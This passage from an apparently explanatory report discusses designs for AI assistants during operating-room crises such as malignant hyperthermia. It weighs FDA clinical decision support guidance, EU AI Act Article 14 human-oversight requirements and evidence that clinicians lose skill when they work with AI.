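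This design introduces the risk that the assistant marks a step as done when it isn't. If a nurse says "the dantrolene's in", meaning in the syringe, and the software records a dose given to the patient, it will start timing the next dose before the patient has had the first. A human reader standing nearby might see that the syringe is still full. The software should therefore ask for confirmation of the few steps where a false record could do serious harm.

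In the third design, the assistant reads the monitors, proposes malignant hyperthermia as the diagnosis and writes a treatment plan. Only this design could help an anesthesiologist who had not thought of the diagnosis. Such an anesthesiologist might blame the fast heart rate on light anesthesia and turn up the gas that was causing the reaction.

This is also the hardest design to check. In 30 seconds, the anesthesiologist could confirm that the signs listed by the assistant were on the monitor, and perhaps that the dose looked familiar. Ruling out the other conditions on the Stanford page would take longer, because it may require running a blood test, examining the patient and asking the surgeons a question. The anesthesiologist might also miss that the plan lacked the warning about calcium channel blockers, unless the reviewed page was open beside it.

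If the assistant is wrong, three or four people may start mixing dantrolene while nobody deals with the real cause. Such errors are a realistic concern even with the most accurate models, given the AnesTRACE results.

Combining the first and third designs may work better. The assistant could ask whether this might be malignant hyperthermia, show the findings for and against it, and then open the reviewed page instead of writing its own treatment plan. The team would still have to judge the diagnosis, but not check every line of a new plan at the same time. The anesthesiologist could switch to a safe anesthetic on suspicion alone, while someone sent a blood sample and asked the surgeons about the gas.

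### What emergency crews and physicians want

Hou and colleagues interviewed 25 emergency medical clinicians from municipal, private and volunteer ambulance services across the United States. The clinicians saw possible benefits in triage (deciding who needs care first), coordination and training, but worried about legal liability, privacy, unreliable technology, advice that ignored the circumstances, loss of professional autonomy, and extra work. Hou and colleagues conclude that these crews coordinate through a shared awareness of the situation, which a badly designed assistant could disrupt.

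Emergency physicians interviewed by Glauser had more specific requests. Alister Martin, who works at Massachusetts General Hospital, compared closing the existing pop-ups in a patient's record to "a sword fight" and expected tools that suggest diagnoses to be more distracting than helpful. Martin would prefer an AI summary of the patient's chart, because physicians have only about three minutes to read the chart before they start making decisions. Hashim Kareemi, a physician in Vancouver, consults a tool that links its answers to published research, and says physicians should follow the links to check the answers. That is reasonable when choosing a replacement drug for a stable patient, but it would take too long in most crises.

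Other physicians want software to suggest what they might be missing. Kerstin de Wit developed a tool that flags patients who may have a blood clot in the lungs, which is easy to miss in a crowded emergency department. But de Wit acknowledges that electronic records have a history of giving warnings that clinicians learn to ignore.

A chart summary may be riskier than it sounds, because it is also new text that somebody has to check. If it left out a relative's dangerous reaction to an anesthetic, the team would lose an important clue to malignant hyperthermia, and a physician with three minutes would be unlikely to find the omission. A safer summary would quote such facts from the record and include a note if the assistant found no family history.

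These opinions help identify obstacles, but they do not show what would work. The ambulance crews were partly describing tools they could only imagine. The German folder trial also showed that whether people like a tool is a poor predictor of whether they will use it.

### The FDA's guidance on time-critical decisions

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but a law passed in 2016 excludes some decision support software from the definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current interpretation of that exclusion. The guidance is not legally binding. To qualify for the exclusion, software has to meet all four of these criteria:

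1. It does not analyze medical images, signals or patterns, such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a single blood result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or offers recommendations. The FDA takes this to exclude software meant to replace or direct the professional's judgment.
4. It allows the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

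Software that fails any criterion remains a device. This does not ban it, but it may need the FDA's clearance or approval before sale.

The FDA bases its reading of criterion 4 partly on automation bias, which can lead people to follow wrong advice or fail to act without a prompt. In a webinar on the earlier version of the guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), FDA staff explained that urgency increases this bias because clinicians do not have time to consider other information.

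The FDA issued that earlier version in September 2022 and replaced it in January 2026. The table compares the two versions.

| Subject | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time-critical decisions, criterion 3 | Software fails | No longer a general reason to fail |
| Time-critical decisions, criterion 4 | Software fails, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis | Same |
| One specific recommendation | Software fails criterion 3 | Still fails, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
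| Causes of automation bias | Urgency, and a single answer instead of a list | Urgency only |

In the first version of the revision, dated January 6, one passage still excluded time-critical software under criterion 3. The National Law Review noted this and suggested that it might be an oversight. According to the revision history in FDA (2026), the agency removed the reference on January 29. Several of the guidance's examples still mention time-critical decisions as a reason for failing "Criterion 3 or 4", so the guidance does not entirely separate time-criticality from criterion 3.

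The revision makes little difference to an assistant for operating-room crises. Software for urgent decisions still fails criterion 4, and failing one criterion is enough to bring it under FDA oversight. An assistant that tracks exhaled carbon dioxide also fails criterion 1, because the FDA counts repeated measurements as a pattern. The more relaxed approach to single recommendations applies only to software that meets the other criteria, so it does not cover such an assistant. For example, the FDA would still oversee software that uses near real-time measurements to predict death during surgery and is meant to guide an immediate response.

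The third design in the malignant hyperthermia case would therefore almost certainly be a device. The second would be too if it used continuous data from the anesthesia machine. The first is harder to classify. The FDA lists software that matches a patient's diagnosis to a guideline as an example of an unregulated function, but only if the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendation. Read literally, the guidance seems to treat any software that calculates a patient's dantrolene dose during a crisis as a device, even if it takes everything else from a reviewed page. That may be stricter than necessary, because such a page needs much less checking than a plan the software has just written.

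The rules that apply also depend on how a company intends its product to be used. Glauser reports that individual emergency physicians are already choosing AI models according to their own tolerance for risk. If one of them asks a general chatbot about an unstable patient, the advice may come from a model that no regulator has assessed for emergencies.

The FDA's view of criterion 4 fits the experiments on wrong advice, in which junior anesthesiologists missed most of the planted errors. When time is short, it is not safe to assume that the clinician will catch the software's mistakes. Regulating the software as a device lets the FDA ask for better evidence before the software reaches an operating room, though it does not give the clinician more time.

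### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act deals with human oversight more directly. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers have to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people assigned to this must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect when it malfunctions
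- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system so that it stops in a safe state

The developer can build the necessary measures into the product, specify them for the hospital to carry out, or both. The article does not set a minimum time for checking an output, but the measures must suit the risks and the context of use. A regulator could reasonably ask whether a team can reject a wrong drug dose within the few seconds available in a crisis.

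Of the five abilities, awareness of automation bias is probably the weakest protection in an emergency, since training did not fully protect the physicians in the Pakistani trial. A stop button is more useful if the team has something to fall back on. For example, the team can silence an assistant that is reading a page aloud and continue with a paper copy.

The hospital also has to decide who oversees the assistant. The leader could keep the authority to reject advice, while a reader could compare the assistant's output with the manual and point out any differences. For remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. It does not require this for a diagnosis or a drug dose.

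Most AI medical devices will count as high-risk. The main exceptions may be a narrow group of low-risk devices that manufacturers can certify themselves, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. An assistant that diagnoses malignant hyperthermia is unlikely to be one of them. According to the industry site MedDeviceGuide, patient triage software can be high-risk even if it is not certified as a medical device, because the law covers it through a separate list of uses.

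Article 14 does not yet apply to any of these systems. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that a law postponing the requirements took effect on July 27, 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives August 2, 2028, as the start date for high-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices. That is a year later than originally planned. For the separate list of uses, the date is December 2, 2027, which is 16 months later than originally planned.

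During the negotiations, industry groups asked that medical devices follow only the EU's existing device rules, and the European Parliament proposed a change in that direction. Taylor Wessing reports that negotiators rejected the change in the final agreement, so manufacturers will have to comply with both sets of rules.

### Keeping the skill to override

Being able to override an assistant does little to help a clinician who can no longer work without one. The best-known evidence of such a loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centers before and after the centers introduced software that points out suspicious growths.

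The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unassisted examinations in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, that is a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the association remained after adjustment for other factors. The result surprised Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, and he suspected that doctors had come to rely too much on the AI (Rogelberg, 2025).

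The study cannot show that AI caused the drop, because nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with the software, and the patients or the season may have differed between the two periods. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warns against attributing the whole change to AI. The news site The Decoder notes that the study involved only one AI system and very experienced doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other study with direct evidence of lost skill.

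Beginners may respond differently. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI later scored better on quality measures than those who had trained conventionally. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so the evidence is weak. Still, software could plausibly show a beginner what to look for and also make an expert less attentive.

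These results apply only loosely to operating-room crises. Endoscopists search for adenomas routinely, but most anesthesiologists rarely treat malignant hyperthermia, so an assistant would take little practice away from them. The greater danger may be to everyday skills, such as noticing that carbon dioxide is rising and asking why. An assistant used to monitor patients during every operation could weaken those skills, which clinicians would need if it failed or gave wrong advice.

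Experience with manuals suggests rehearsal as a remedy, although nobody appears to have tested whether it prevents this kind of loss. Hou and colleagues cite a simulation in which paramedics under high stress still carried out well-rehearsed checklist actions, but their communication, memory of the case and overall performance got worse. Rehearsing a list may therefore protect the listed steps better than it protects judgment.

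Teams would need to practice diagnosis as well. In some simulations, they could switch the assistant off and use only the paper manual. In others, the assistant could give a wrong diagnosis or dose so that the team could practice rejecting it. The team could also name the causes it considers likely before looking at the assistant's suggestions. AHRQ notes that people remember information better when they produce it themselves than when they only read it.

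Occasional simulations probably can't maintain a skill that clinicians normally keep up through daily work. Experts quoted by The Decoder recommend regular practice without AI and monitoring of doctors' performance. An anesthesia department could do both by turning off the assistant's advice during some routine operations, leaving the ordinary alarms on, and recording how quickly clinicians notice and explain changes in the patient.
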